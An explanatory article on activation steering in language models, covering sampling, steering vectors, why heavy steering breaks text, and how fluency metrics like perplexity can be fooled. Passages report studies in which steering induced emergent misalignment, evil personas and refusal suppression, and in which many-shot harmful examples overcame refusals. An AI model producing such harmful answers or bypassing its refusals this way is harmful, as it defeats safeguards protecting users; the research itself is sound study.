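# Keeping steered language model output fluent, and what it costs in steering effect

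## How activation steering and token sampling work

Activation steering changes a large language model's behaviour while it runs, without changing its trained weights. The model generates text through a series of numerical calculations, and steering adds a chosen set of numbers to the intermediate results. A modest addition can make the output more cheerful, more cautious or more likely to mention weddings. A large one usually makes it repetitive, ungrammatical and unrelated to the question. Researchers have therefore devised several ways to limit steering so that the output stays readable, but these limits can also weaken the intended behaviour.

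### From a prompt to a sampled token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model first converts each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers (1,600 of them in GPT-2-XL, an early OpenAI model). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The Transformer Circuits Thread describes each layer as taking its input from a running total, called the residual stream, and adding its result back to it. The numbers in the stream at a given layer are that layer's activations.

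After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the final position's activations into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. The decoder, the program that picks the output, draws one token from this distribution and appends it to the text. The model then repeats the calculation for the next token.

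For the prompt "The weather today is", a toy model with a vocabulary of four tokens might assign logits of 3.0 to "cold", 2.5 to "mild", 1.0 to "glorious" and −3.0 to "joy". The exponentials of these logits are 20.1, 12.2, 2.7 and 0.05, which sum to 35.0. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 57.3%, 34.8%, 7.8% and 0.1%. "Joy", which is the wrong part of speech here, has about a one in 700 chance of being sampled.

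Temperature, written T, controls how random the draw is. The decoder divides every logit by T before the softmax, so a value below 1 concentrates probability on the most likely tokens and a value above 1 spreads it out. The ranking of the tokens does not change. At T = 2, the chance of "joy" rises from 0.14% to 2.3%. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) reports that model vendors and inference software usually default to values between 0.6 and 1.0.

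Even at T = 1, sampling from the whole vocabulary can make text incoherent. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) attributed this incoherence in GPT-2 text to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of improbable tokens, to which the model gives too much probability in total. If each step has a 1% chance of producing a bad token, a 200-token passage has only a 13% chance of containing none.

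Truncation rules remove the least probable tokens before sampling and rescale the probabilities of the rest. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. With k = 2, the example keeps "cold" and "mild". Top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach a total of p, and at p = 0.9 it keeps the same two. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the most probable token's. With a fraction of 0.1, the threshold in the example is 5.7%, which keeps "glorious" and removes "joy". *Control the Temperature* (2025) covers ε-sampling alongside these three. ε-sampling applies the same probability threshold, ε, at every step.

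Whether a sampling threshold is fixed or proportional matters for much of the later work on steering. Min-p uses a proportional threshold, dropping tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with a fraction of 0.1, where the threshold is 0.08 if the top token has probability 0.8 and 0.005 if it has probability 0.05. The rule is therefore strict when one token dominates and lenient when many continuations are plausible. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a sentence about rainbows that should end in "light". The model gives that word 98.3% at temperature 1 but only 34.4% at temperature 3, where "water" rises from 0.1% to 3.4%. Min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight". On a fantasy story with many reasonable next words, it keeps all six candidates the paper lists.

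With top-p and min-p, it matters whether the decoder truncates before or after applying the temperature, because temperature changes the probabilities these rules use. Top-k keeps the same tokens either way because it depends only on their ranking. How much truncation helps is disputed. La Rosa tested thirteen open-weight models on mathematics and general-knowledge questions. No truncation rule beat plain sampling at temperature 0.7 or 1.0 on the models whose accuracy held up as the temperature rose, but every rule recovered accuracy on the models that collapsed into endless or answerless output at 1.3. On this evidence, truncation helps when text is already breaking down, which is the problem steering researchers need to fix.

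### Building a steering vector and adding it

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, introduced the technique in the form now common, under the name Activation Addition. Their method needs two short prompts that differ in the property of interest, such as "Love" and "Hate":

1. Pad the prompts to the same length and run the model on each.
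2. Record the activations at a chosen layer and subtract those of "Hate" from those of "Love". The difference is the steering vector.
3. Multiply the vector by a coefficient, add it to the activations of the user's prompt at the same layer, and let the remaining layers run as usual.

Activation steering relies on the hypothesis that models represent many concepts as directions in activation space, so that moving the activations along a direction strengthens the corresponding concept. Turner and colleagues measured how a "weddings" vector changed the probabilities of individual tokens in about 500,000 tokens of web text. Where "bride" occurred, the steered model gave it, on average, about five times the probability the original model did. The probabilities of "wedding", "married" and "dress" also rose, as did those of "OG" and "08", which have no evident link to weddings.

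A single pair of prompts gives a noisy vector, since "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs. Each pair consisted of one multiple-choice question with two different answer letters appended, one matching the behaviour and one opposing it, so that whatever the two texts shared cancelled out. The general recipe, difference of means, does not require matched pairs. It takes the average activation over texts that show the behaviour and subtracts the average over texts that do not:

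v = mean(h over positive texts) − mean(h over negative texts)

Fifty texts of each kind are enough for the experiments in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026). The paper also covers a common alternative, which is to train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart and use its weights as the vector. Steering then replaces the activations h with h + αv, where α is the steering coefficient. Researchers differ on where in the text to add the vector. Turner and colleagues changed only the first positions of the prompt, while Panickssery and colleagues changed every position after the prompt.

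Suppose a model's residual stream holds just two numbers. Two joyful texts give activations (0.8, 1.1) and (1.2, 0.9), and two gloomy ones give (0.9, 0.2) and (1.1, −0.2). The means are (1, 1) and (1, 0), so their difference is v = (0, 1). Let the weather prompt have h = (1, 0), and let the unembedding weights be (3, −0.5) for "cold", (2.5, 0) for "mild", (1, 1) for "glorious" and (−3, 2) for "joy". The dot product of each pair of weights with h gives the logits used above. With α = 2, the activations become (1, 2) and the logits become 2, 2.5, 3 and 1.

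| Next token | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 57.3% | 17.4% | 0.9% |
| mild | 34.8% | 28.7% | 3.9% |
| glorious | 7.8% | 47.4% | 47.6% |
| joy | 0.1% | 6.4% | 47.6% |

Steering, unlike temperature, changes the order of the tokens by probability. At α = 2, the cheerful adjective "glorious" is the most likely token. Doubling α to 4 barely raises the probability of "glorious" but brings "joy" to nearly half the total, although "joy" is the token least suited to the sentence. It rises because it is the token most aligned with the vector. Ordinary truncation would not help at α = 4. For example, min-p with a fraction of 0.1, computed on the steered probabilities, would keep "joy" and discard "cold" and "mild".

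Most experiments on real models add the vector at a middle layer, which also changes what the later layers compute. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) expresses the resulting logits as the unembedding of a normalised sum of three terms: the original activations; αv, which the residual stream carries forward unchanged; and a remainder for the changes in the later layers' outputs. The normalisation rescales the sum, so the logits do not keep growing in proportion to α as they do in the toy model.

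### The coefficient is not the effect

The steering coefficient sets how strongly the steering vector is applied. The steering effect is how much more often or more strongly the target behaviour appears than it does without steering. For example, with the "weddings" vector applied at the best layer, over 90% of completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% of unsteered completions.

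The same steering coefficient can have very different effects on different behaviours. Panickssery and colleagues applied a coefficient of +1 to the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat and recorded the average probability of the answer that matched each behaviour. It rose from 0.57 to 0.83 for corrigibility (here, a willingness to accept changes to oneself) but fell from 0.63 to 0.60 for sycophancy. One reason for such differences is that the method ignores how much of the behaviour a given context already produces, a limitation that *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the expression of most traits peaked at moderate coefficients and declined at higher ones. Coefficients from different studies are not directly comparable, because some researchers scale their vectors to unit length and others do not.

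### Plausibility, fluency and coherence

Three qualities of steered text are easy to confuse. Plausibility is how probable the text is under the unsteered model. Fluency is how natural and grammatical it is, whatever its content. Coherence is whether it makes sense as a whole and answers its prompt. If the prompt asks for a cake recipe, a well-written paragraph on tax law is fluent but not coherent. Plausible text can also be poor. When Holtzman and colleagues searched for highly probable continuations under GPT-2, the resulting text repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over.

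Perplexity is a standard measure of plausibility. It is calculated by averaging the negative logarithm of each token's probability over the text, then taking the exponential. If the unsteered model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.01, the average is 2.23 and the perplexity is 9.3. If the last probability were 0.5 instead, the perplexity would be 2.5, so the one unlikely token accounts for most of the figure. Some researchers report the average itself, called cross-entropy, as in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), where it rises more evenly with the coefficient than perplexity does. Researchers also often use perplexity as a stand-in for fluency, although it is an unreliable one.

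Perplexity scores a finished text. To compare two sets of predictions before any token has been drawn, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write p for the unsteered model's next-token distribution and q for the steered model's. Then

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) · ln( q(x) / p(x) )

where the sum runs over all tokens x and the result is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two distributions agree. For the weather example at α = 2 it comes to 0.84 nats. "Joy" contributes 0.24 of that, although it holds only 6% of the steered probability, because steering has made it 45 times more likely. The order of the arguments matters: KL(p‖q) is 0.60 nats, and "joy" hardly affects it. A limit on KL(q‖p) is thus the more sensitive of the two to improbable tokens that steering has promoted.

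A KL value measures how much predictions change, but not in which direction. Turner and colleagues found that their "anger" vector changed GPT-2-XL's predictions less, as measured by KL, than a random vector of the same length. Yet the anger vector made the text angrier, while the random vector had no visible effect on the text's topic.

### Why researchers steer, and why they need plausible text

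The most familiar use of steering is to control a model's style or behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that steering vectors usually need less data than fine-tuning (further training of the model's weights) and take little compute to apply. *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026), for instance, produces training data using one set of vectors that steers a model towards each of eleven languages and another that steers it towards the qualities of human-written text. Text with broken sentences would be unsuitable for training data or for a chatbot.

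Other researchers steer to find out what a representation does. If adding a direction reliably produces a behaviour, that is evidence that the direction helps to cause it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) adds a unit-length vector at layer 40 and always takes the most probable token, so differences between outputs are not due to chance. It also includes a control run at α = 0. This kind of causal inference fails if the text becomes incoherent, because almost any large disturbance will change what a model writes. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which uses steering to test whether character traits drive strategic choices, reports a loss of coherence at the extremes of its coefficient range.

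Steering can also bring out behaviour that ordinary prompting seldom or never reveals. Turner and colleagues suspected that models have abilities and information that nobody yet knows how to elicit. Plausibility in the strict sense matters most for this use, because a disturbing answer that the unsteered model would essentially never give may be an artefact of the steering. If the unsteered model might give that answer even once in a million attempts, the answer is a finding about that model.

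### Where a constraint can act

An experimenter can constrain the activations directly by steering only at certain tokens, varying the steering strength from token to token, or keeping the steered activation h + αv within the range that the model normally produces.

A fluency constraint can also act on the next-token distribution, after the steered logits are computed and before a token is sampled. For example, it can exclude tokens that the unsteered model considers too unlikely. In the weather example, excluding every token whose unsteered probability is below 10% of the most likely token's rules out "joy" at any steering strength. At α = 4, the sampled token is then "glorious" 91% of the time. Limits on the divergence between q and p also act at this stage.

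Another way to keep output fluent is to change how the coefficient is chosen and leave the steering method as it is. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing the coefficient that maximises the presence of the target concept while keeping the rise in cross-entropy below a set limit. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes a search for the coefficient at which coherence, as scored by an LLM judge (a language model that grades text), falls to 80, and compares methods by how strongly the trait appears at that coefficient.

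## Why text breaks down when steering gets stronger

In the weather example, heavy steering favoured "joy", the token least suited to the sentence. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that something similar happens across a class of simplified language models, and they found much the same pattern in eleven real ones. Their theory covers a single next-token prediction. A full answer can fail in other ways, because each steered token becomes part of the context for the next.

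### A model simple enough to solve

In the theory, a concept is a set of tokens, such as lowercase letters, uppercase letters or Greek letters. These sets are equal in size, don't overlap and together make up the vocabulary. Every context (the text before the token to be predicted) contains tokens from only one set, but the next token may come from any set. The first main assumption is that each token has the same probability after every context from its own set, and a single lower probability after all other contexts. For instance, "e" is more likely after "languag" than after "LANGUAG".

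The model is little more than a lookup table, with no attention and no stack of layers. Each context has its own vector h, which training can set freely, and a matrix converts that vector into logits. The second main assumption is perfect training, meaning that the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in its training data. This is realistic for such a small problem, since ordinary gradient descent reached a loss of 1.3318, against a theoretical minimum of about 1.3317.

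Steering again adds a difference-of-means vector to h. To describe its effect, the paper gives each token z a log-odds score, M(z). This is the token's average log-probability after the positive contexts minus its average log-probability after the negative ones. The steered probability is then

q(z) = p(z) · exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(x) · exp(αM(x))

where the sum runs over all tokens x. Steering multiplies each token's original probability by exp(αM(z)), and the division makes the results add up to one. Under the first assumption, every token of the target concept has a positive score, and every other token has a score of zero or below.

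### Why most probabilities rise and then fall

The formula gives a simple rule for what happens as α increases. The slope of a token's probability is

dq(z)/dα = q(z) · (M(z) − average of M under q)

A token therefore gains probability while its score is above the current average and loses probability once its score is below it. The average keeps rising because steering moves probability towards high-scoring tokens. Most tokens eventually fall below the average, so their probabilities rise, peak and then fall. Off-target tokens have lower scores than target tokens, so they peak first. Some peak at a negative α and only decline under positive steering. The exceptions are the highest-scoring tokens, which rise throughout, and the lowest-scoring tokens, which fall throughout.

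The weather model follows the same formula. Apart from a constant that cancels out, the scores are −0.5 for "cold", 0 for "mild", 1 for "glorious" and 2 for "joy".

| | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 3 | α = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 57.3% | 37.9% | 4.9% | 0.0% |
| mild | 34.8% | 37.9% | 13.3% | 0.1% |
| glorious | 7.8% | 23.0% | 59.8% | 11.9% |
| joy | 0.1% | 1.1% | 22.0% | 88.0% |
| average score | −0.21 | 0.06 | 1.01 | 1.88 |

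The probability of "mild" peaks at about α = 0.8, when the average score reaches 0. That of "glorious" peaks just below α = 3, when the average reaches 1, and then falls as the probability of "joy" approaches 100%. If several tokens shared the top score, they would split that 100% in proportion to their unsteered probabilities.

The formula also shows why strong steering damages text. Only p(z) contains information about the current sentence, including which words would be grammatical. M(z) comes from the texts used to build the vector and is the same for every prompt. As α grows, the exponential factor outweighs p(z), so the choice of token depends less on the sentence. At lower α there is a useful range where target tokens are likely but the distribution has not collapsed onto a few of them. This range depends on p(z), so a coefficient that suits one prompt can be too high for another.

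### More of the concept, worse predictions

The total probability of the target concept always increases with α in this model, along an S-shaped curve. The other concepts lose out in different ways. A concept whose tokens all have the lowest scores declines steadily. One with neither the highest-scoring nor the lowest-scoring tokens ends up with no probability at either extreme of α. (The paper's commentary has such a concept returning to its unsteered probability, but the formula in the theorem sends it to zero.)

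Stronger steering can raise the total probability of a concept's words while making the useful ones much less likely. In the weather example, the combined probability of "glorious" and "joy" rises from 7.9% at α = 0 to 81.8% at α = 3 and 99.9% at α = 6. But from α = 3 to α = 6, the probability of the useful word, "glorious", falls from 59.8% to 11.9%. A measure that counts only cheerful words would still show an improvement.

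Taimeskhanov and colleagues also worked out how steering affects cross-entropy, here the average negative log-probability that the steered model gives to ordinary text. For small α, the increase is

½ · α² · (variance of M over the unsteered predictions, averaged over contexts)

A perfectly trained model is already at its minimum loss, so a small steering coefficient α raises the loss very little, with no term proportional to α. Doubling a small α therefore makes the increase about four times as large. The increase is largest for vectors whose scores differ widely among the tokens to which the model already assigns high probability.

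Any steering that changes the predictions raises this cross-entropy, but the text isn't necessarily broken. A model steered to be cheerful predicts ordinary web pages less accurately even if every sentence it writes is well formed.

The quadratic rule holds only near α = 0. At large α, the simplified model's cross-entropy keeps rising roughly in proportion to α, but a transformer's levels off because transformers normalise their activations before each calculation. Later layers can therefore add only a bounded amount to the residual stream, while αv grows without limit, so the final normalisation leaves only the direction of v. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that, when the vector is added at every position, the logits approach those of the normalised steering vector alone. The prompt then no longer affects the output, so a question about the weather and a request for a recipe get the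 same next-token distribution, and raising α further changes almost nothing.

### The theory on eleven real models

The eleven models range from a one-layer transformer with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion, and include versions of GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 2 and Mistral. Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered them towards twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics. For most experiments, they built each steering vector from 500 generated texts that expressed the concept and 500 that the model wrote from an empty prompt. They repeated the tests with ten texts of each kind and found the same patterns.

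To check individual tokens, the researchers took the eight most probable ones at α = 200 and traced their probabilities across smaller coefficients. Most rose and then fell, while a few kept rising, as the theorem predicts. The tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" for steering towards joy, and "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for steering towards mathematics. This is good evidence for the tokens that matter most under heavy steering, but weaker evidence for the rest of the vocabulary, because the researchers selected tokens that were prominent at a high coefficient.

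The theory was less successful at predicting which tokens would dominate. At the final layer, the dominant tokens tended to have the most extreme scores, but at the middle layers, where most researchers steer, they generally did not. Steering at early layers also produced dominant tokens that were less related to the concept.

To measure concept probability, the researchers sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every coefficient, and an LLM judge, Gemma 3 12B, decided whether each completion expressed the concept. The S-shaped curve appeared in most cases. Sometimes punctuation became the most probable token and the output degenerated. In one test of the concept "evil", the curve rose, dipped and rose again because the judge had counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. Stricter instructions to the judge removed most of the early rise.

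Under its standard instructions, the judge accepted any word linked to the concept, even in nonsensical text. This helps explain an apparent conflict with *What Can We Actually Steer?*, where trait expression peaked at moderate coefficients. A string of angry words counts as anger under those instructions but portrays an angry character poorly.

The cross-entropy results were the clearest. On a million tokens of web text, every model's cross-entropy followed the predicted U-shape around α = 0 and plateaued at large coefficients.

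Real models break most of the theory's assumptions. Ordinary prompts mix many concepts, and a trait such as sycophancy does not correspond to a fixed list of tokens. Real models also face prompts they have never seen, and they do not reproduce their training frequencies exactly. Normalisation and the layers after the steering point make the logits depend nonlinearly on α, which probably explains why the scores do not identify the winning tokens at middle layers. Some assumptions can be relaxed. For example, the main theorems still hold if a token's probability varies among contexts of its own concept, provided that target tokens keep positive scores and other tokens do not. The predicted curve shapes have held up well on real models, but the theory cannot yet predict the coefficient at which a particular model will fail.

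### How suddenly answers collapse

In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) measured the breakdown in complete answers. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave harmfully in unrelated areas. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to write insecure code. They then ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 6,000 coding requests and used the average difference in activations as the steering vector.

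They added this vector to the original model at each of its first 16 layers and gave it 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer's coherence from 0 to 100, and answers above 50 passed.

| α | Coherent answers (of 313) | Mean coherence | Coherent and harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 | 94.05 | 1 |
| 3 | 63 | 26.43 | 40 |
| 5 | 4 | 4.30 | 0 |

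Harmful behaviour was most frequent at α values between those in the first two rows. At α = 2.5, 117 answers were both coherent and harmful, so at least 117 were coherent. Raising α to 3 cut the number of coherent answers to 63, so the useful range can end abruptly. One answer at α = 3 began by repeating the same markup tag four times, and the answer to the same request at α = 5 began with a line-break tag and end-of-text markers.

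At α = 5, the model gave no harmful answers because it had almost stopped giving answers at all, not because it had become safe again. A count of coherent, harmful answers is low both when steering is too weak to work and when it is strong enough to destroy the text, so the count should be reported with a separate measure of coherence.

These coefficients apply to a vector added at 16 layers, a much larger intervention than adding one at a single layer. Cao and colleagues also steered the same model at α = 3 with a vector derived from secure code, using only layers 22 to 25, and all 313 answers were coherent. The coefficient alone therefore cannot explain the collapse. Both the vector and the layers differed between the two runs, so either or both could be responsible.

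### Amplifying a trait breaks text sooner than suppressing it

The direction of steering matters too. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards and away from six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser" (chronically helpless). They used 200 combinations of instructions and questions per trait and repeated each experiment five times. GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers for the trait and for coherence.

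Strong enough steering reduced coherence whether the researchers amplified a trait or suppressed it, but with amplification the fall began at a smaller coefficient and was steeper. All six personas showed this pattern in both models. The researchers think this is because amplification pushes a model towards text it would rarely produce, while suppression moves it towards its usual neutral style.

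The full probability formula can explain this difference, but the quadratic formula for cross-entropy cannot, because α² is the same for α = 2 and α = −2. In the weather example, KL(p‖q) is 0.24 nats at α = −2 and 0.60 at α = 2. Negative steering favours "cold", which was already the most likely word and fits the sentence, while positive steering shifts probability to words that were unlikely before steering.

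Standard benchmark scores were poor early signs of the collapse. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by no more than 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at coefficients where the text was incoherent. One likely reason is that a multiple-choice question needs only one correct choice, while a long answer has to stay coherent for hundreds of tokens. IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, declined modestly and only after coherence had started to fail.

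Izawa and colleagues also did not find perplexity a dependable signal of coherence. In Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity worsened by similar amounts in both steering directions, but coherence loss differed between them. In Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity rose more in the amplifying direction and loosely followed the loss of coherence.

Izawa and colleagues suspected that text breaks down partly because of where the vector is added. The residual stream carries information about facts, grammar and style together, so a vector taken from it may contain much that is unrelated to the persona. They instead steered only three attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier positions to the current one. For each method, they calculated the average trait score it could reach with coherence at 80 or above. For the humorous persona in Qwen2.5-7B, this score was 60.7 with the three heads and 17.8 with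 the usual residual-stream steering. The heads gave the best result in 20 of 24 comparisons across the two models, which supports the idea that irrelevant content in the vector causes part of the breakdown. Most of the exceptions were attempts to amplify harmful traits in Llama, where steering the residual stream directly after the attention step worked better.

### Activations that no prompt can produce

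Another explanation for the collapse is that steering puts a model into internal states that never occur in normal use. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves a strict version of this premise, showing that steering almost surely creates activations that no prompt can produce. The function from prompts to activations is therefore not surjective, meaning that it cannot reach every point in its target space.

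A model with a limited context window accepts a finite number of prompts, and each prompt produces one activation at a given layer and position. These activations are isolated points in a continuous space, so adding a randomly chosen vector to one of them has zero probability of landing exactly on another.

Real steering vectors are not random, since researchers compute them from the model's own activations. The proof handles this by treating the distance between a steered activation and a natural one as a function of the model's weights:

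1. The function is smooth in a strong sense (real-analytic), because addition and all the model's operations are.
2. A function of this kind is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume.
3. For any two different prompts, there is at least one setting of the weights at which the distance is not zero.
4. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore have zero probability of producing a match.

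Mishra and colleagues relied on earlier work showing that ordinary training for a finite number of steps preserves this kind of property. Their result covers difference-of-means vectors built from at least two texts on each side. They also considered a vector designed to make the steered and natural activations match at one position, and proved that the activations almost surely differ at the next. The proofs assume exact real numbers, so they don't cover the rounding that computers do, but an experiment on a model with weights rounded to four bits still found no matches.

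The researchers tested three models with about a billion parameters or fewer, using one vector that suppresses refusals and another that induces an evil persona. An algorithm called SipIt tried every token in the vocabulary at each position to find the one whose activation matched. It recovered every prompt from unsteered activations but failed at the first token every time when the activations were steered. When they instead took the token with the nearest activation at each position, they usually got the original prompt back word for word, and running that prompt produced unsteered answers.

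A steered activation can be unreachable and still produce fluent text. The theorem applies to any fixed non-zero coefficient, however small. At α = 0.001, the activation would be just as unreachable as at α = 10, but the predictions would be almost identical to the original ones, because small changes in activations cause small changes in logits. Unreachability alone therefore cannot explain a collapse that occurs only at high coefficients. In the experiments, the steered answers were often fluent. For example, one model that normally refused to write a hacking program gave a readable answer based on a network-scanning tool.

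Different activations can also lead to similar behaviour. Mishra and colleagues placed up to 64 examples of harmful questions and answers before a new question. With 32 or 64 examples, this often overcame the model's refusals, as steering did, but the activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew. The proof covers only the model's internal states. Under plain sampling, the softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so the unsteered model could in principle write anything the steered model writes, though the probability may be extremely small.

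Fluency probably depends more on how close a steered activation is to normal activations than on whether it matches one exactly. Methods that return activations to their normal range are based on this working assumption. Mishra and colleagues left the question of closeness to future work.

### How a repetition keeps itself going

At each new position, a steered model's activations depend on the token just sampled and on the steered activations at all earlier positions, and steering then adds the vector again. An odd token can therefore affect everything that comes after it.

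Language models also tend to continue patterns in their context. Attention heads known as induction heads, for example, raise the probability of whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. This is useful for repeating a name correctly, but it can also turn one unwanted repetition into a loop:

1. Steering raises the probability of a token related to the target concept.
2. The decoder samples the token and adds it to the context.
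3. The model's tendency to copy raises the token's probability further, while the vector continues to favour it.
4. The decoder samples it again, which gives the model a stronger pattern to continue.

The weather example shows roughly how fast this happens. Suppose each "joy" already in the context adds 1 to that token's logit and the other logits stay the same.

| Earlier uses of "joy" | Unsteered | Steered at α = 2 |
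|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 6.4% |
| 1 | 0.4% | 15.7% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 33.6% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 57.9% |
| 4 | 7.2% | 78.9% |

Both models are equally prone to copying, but only the steered one is likely to get stuck repeating a word. Over 50 steps like the first, the chance of drawing "joy" at least once is about 96% with steering and 7% without it. After three uses, the steered model is more likely than not to produce the word again. The repeated word's high probability leaves less for the end-of-text token, so the loop may continue until the answer reaches its maximum length. Repetition measures count this kind of output. The bonus of 1 is invented, but any sizeable bonus would have a similar effect. Neither collapse study isolated this mechanism.

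At extreme coefficients, text can repeat even without copying. Once the logits depend only on the steering vector, every step has the same next-token distribution. Greedy decoding then repeats the most probable token indefinitely, while sampling at T = 1 produces a random mix of the few tokens that share most of the probability.

Switching steering off partway through an answer may come too late to stop repetition, since the repeated words remain in the context. Even brief steering can affect the text that follows. In their main experiments, Cao and colleagues steered Qwen3.5-27B while it read the prompt and wrote its first three tokens, then let it continue unsteered for up to 600 tokens in total. Even so, 23% of its answers to the StrongREJECT requests were coherent and harmful, compared with none from the unsteered model. The first few tokens and the stored activations from the steered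 prompt were enough to influence the rest of the answer.

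## How fluency is measured and where the measures fail

Steering experiments can produce hundreds of thousands of answers, so researchers depend on automatic measures of fluency. The most common one is perplexity, but a repetition loop that a person would notice at once can score better on it than ordinary writing. A steering method may therefore look harmless in a table of results even though its output is unusable.

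### Perplexity under the unsteered model

The simplest check is to run the unsteered model p over the finished text and calculate the perplexity. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln p(xₜ | prompt, x₁ … xₜ₋₁) )

where the sum runs over all positions t. This needs no second model and measures plausibility directly. It is a poor guide to fluency, as the "joy" loop from the weather example shows. With the same copying bonus as before, the unsteered model gives the eleventh "joy" in a row a probability of 97%. The first ten uses contribute 26.4 nats between them, and all the later ones together contribute less than 0.1. Perplexity is an average, so it falls as the loop gets longer.

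| Text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Ordinary samples from the unsteered model | 2.4 |
| "joy" 10 times | 14.1 |
| "joy" 20 times | 3.8 |
| "joy" 100 times | 1.3 |

From about 30 repetitions onwards, the loop scores better than normal output.

Averaging also hides isolated errors. If a 200-token answer has a perplexity of 10, replacing one typical token with a one-in-a-million token raises the perplexity only to 10.6. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved an extreme case of this for transformers that copy strings of bits. If a model copies one endless string with certainty, there are other strings that it copies wrongly, even though its average log-perplexity on them approaches zero as they get longer. They saw the same trend in Gemma 3 4B when they compared a string of zeros with one that ended in a single 1. Their result concerns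 a task with a known right answer, but perplexity on free text is averaged in the same way.

Perplexity under the unsteered model p also rises when steering succeeds, because even well-formed text in the target style is usually less probable under that model. A rise can therefore reflect damage to the text, the intended effect of steering, or both.

A low value doesn't mean the text makes sense, either. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, studied sentences about impossible events, such as baking a cake inside a freezer, and meaningless ones, such as baking it inside a sigh. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, directions in the activations separated probable, improbable, impossible and meaningless events at least as well as sentence probability did, and sometimes far better.

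### Perplexity under an outside model

Scoring the text with a different model, often GPT-2-large, removes the direct link to p. Much of the criticism of this version comes from work on diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in several rounds and usually have no exact perplexity of their own. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, split the measure into two parts. If G is the generator's distribution over whole texts and R is the scoring model's, then

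ln(perplexity) = (1/N) · [ entropy of G + KL(G‖R) ]

The KL term falls when the generated texts become more like those the scoring model would write, and the entropy falls when they become less varied. Either change improves perplexity, so a better score doesn't show which one occurred. A generator that always writes the scoring model's single most probable text gets the best possible score, better even than samples from the scoring model itself.

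Franca and Tong then built text generators that need no training. One of them lists the 400 most common tokens of a web corpus in order of frequency, then starts again. Under GPT-2-large, its output had a perplexity of 19.6, compared with 17.1 for real web text and 20.7 for a trained diffusion model with 1.3 billion parameters. The scoring model probably learns to copy the list after one full pass, as the unsteered model does with "joy".

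*Generative Frontiers* (2026) describes the common safeguard of reporting the entropy of token frequencies within each text alongside perplexity. Low entropy reveals a text that repeats one word over and over, but the list of 400 tokens passed this check because its entropy was 5.93, higher than the 5.48 of real text.

Unusually low perplexity can be a warning sign. *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026) tests models that rewrite machine text in a human style. Measured with GPT-2, human writing had a perplexity of 23.69. Text from two smaller models was close to that, at 26.69 and 27.15, while text from Mistral-7B scored 9.03. Ranking by lowest perplexity would put Mistral-7B first, although its text was far more predictable than the human writing.

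### KL divergence per token

The average KL divergence over a text is

(1/N) · Σ KL( q(· | prompt, x₁ … xₜ₋₁) ‖ p(· | prompt, x₁ … xₜ₋₁) )

Some divergence is the unavoidable price of a steering effect. To raise the share of wedding-related completions from 2% to 90%, roughly what the "weddings" vector achieved, any method must have a total divergence of at least

0.9 · ln(0.9/0.02) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.98) ≈ 3.2 nats

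over the whole completion. That is 0.08 nats per token for a completion of 40 tokens, even if the writing is flawless.

The average divergence also depends on which text it covers. When it is measured on the steered model's own output, it soon falls if that output starts to loop. In the weather example at α = 2, the divergence is 0.84 nats at the first step but only 0.03 after ten uses of "joy", because by then both models give another "joy" a high probability. An average over ordinary web text leaves out the steered model's own mistakes.

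### Counting repeated and distinct words

Repetition is easy to count without any language model. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, and

distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

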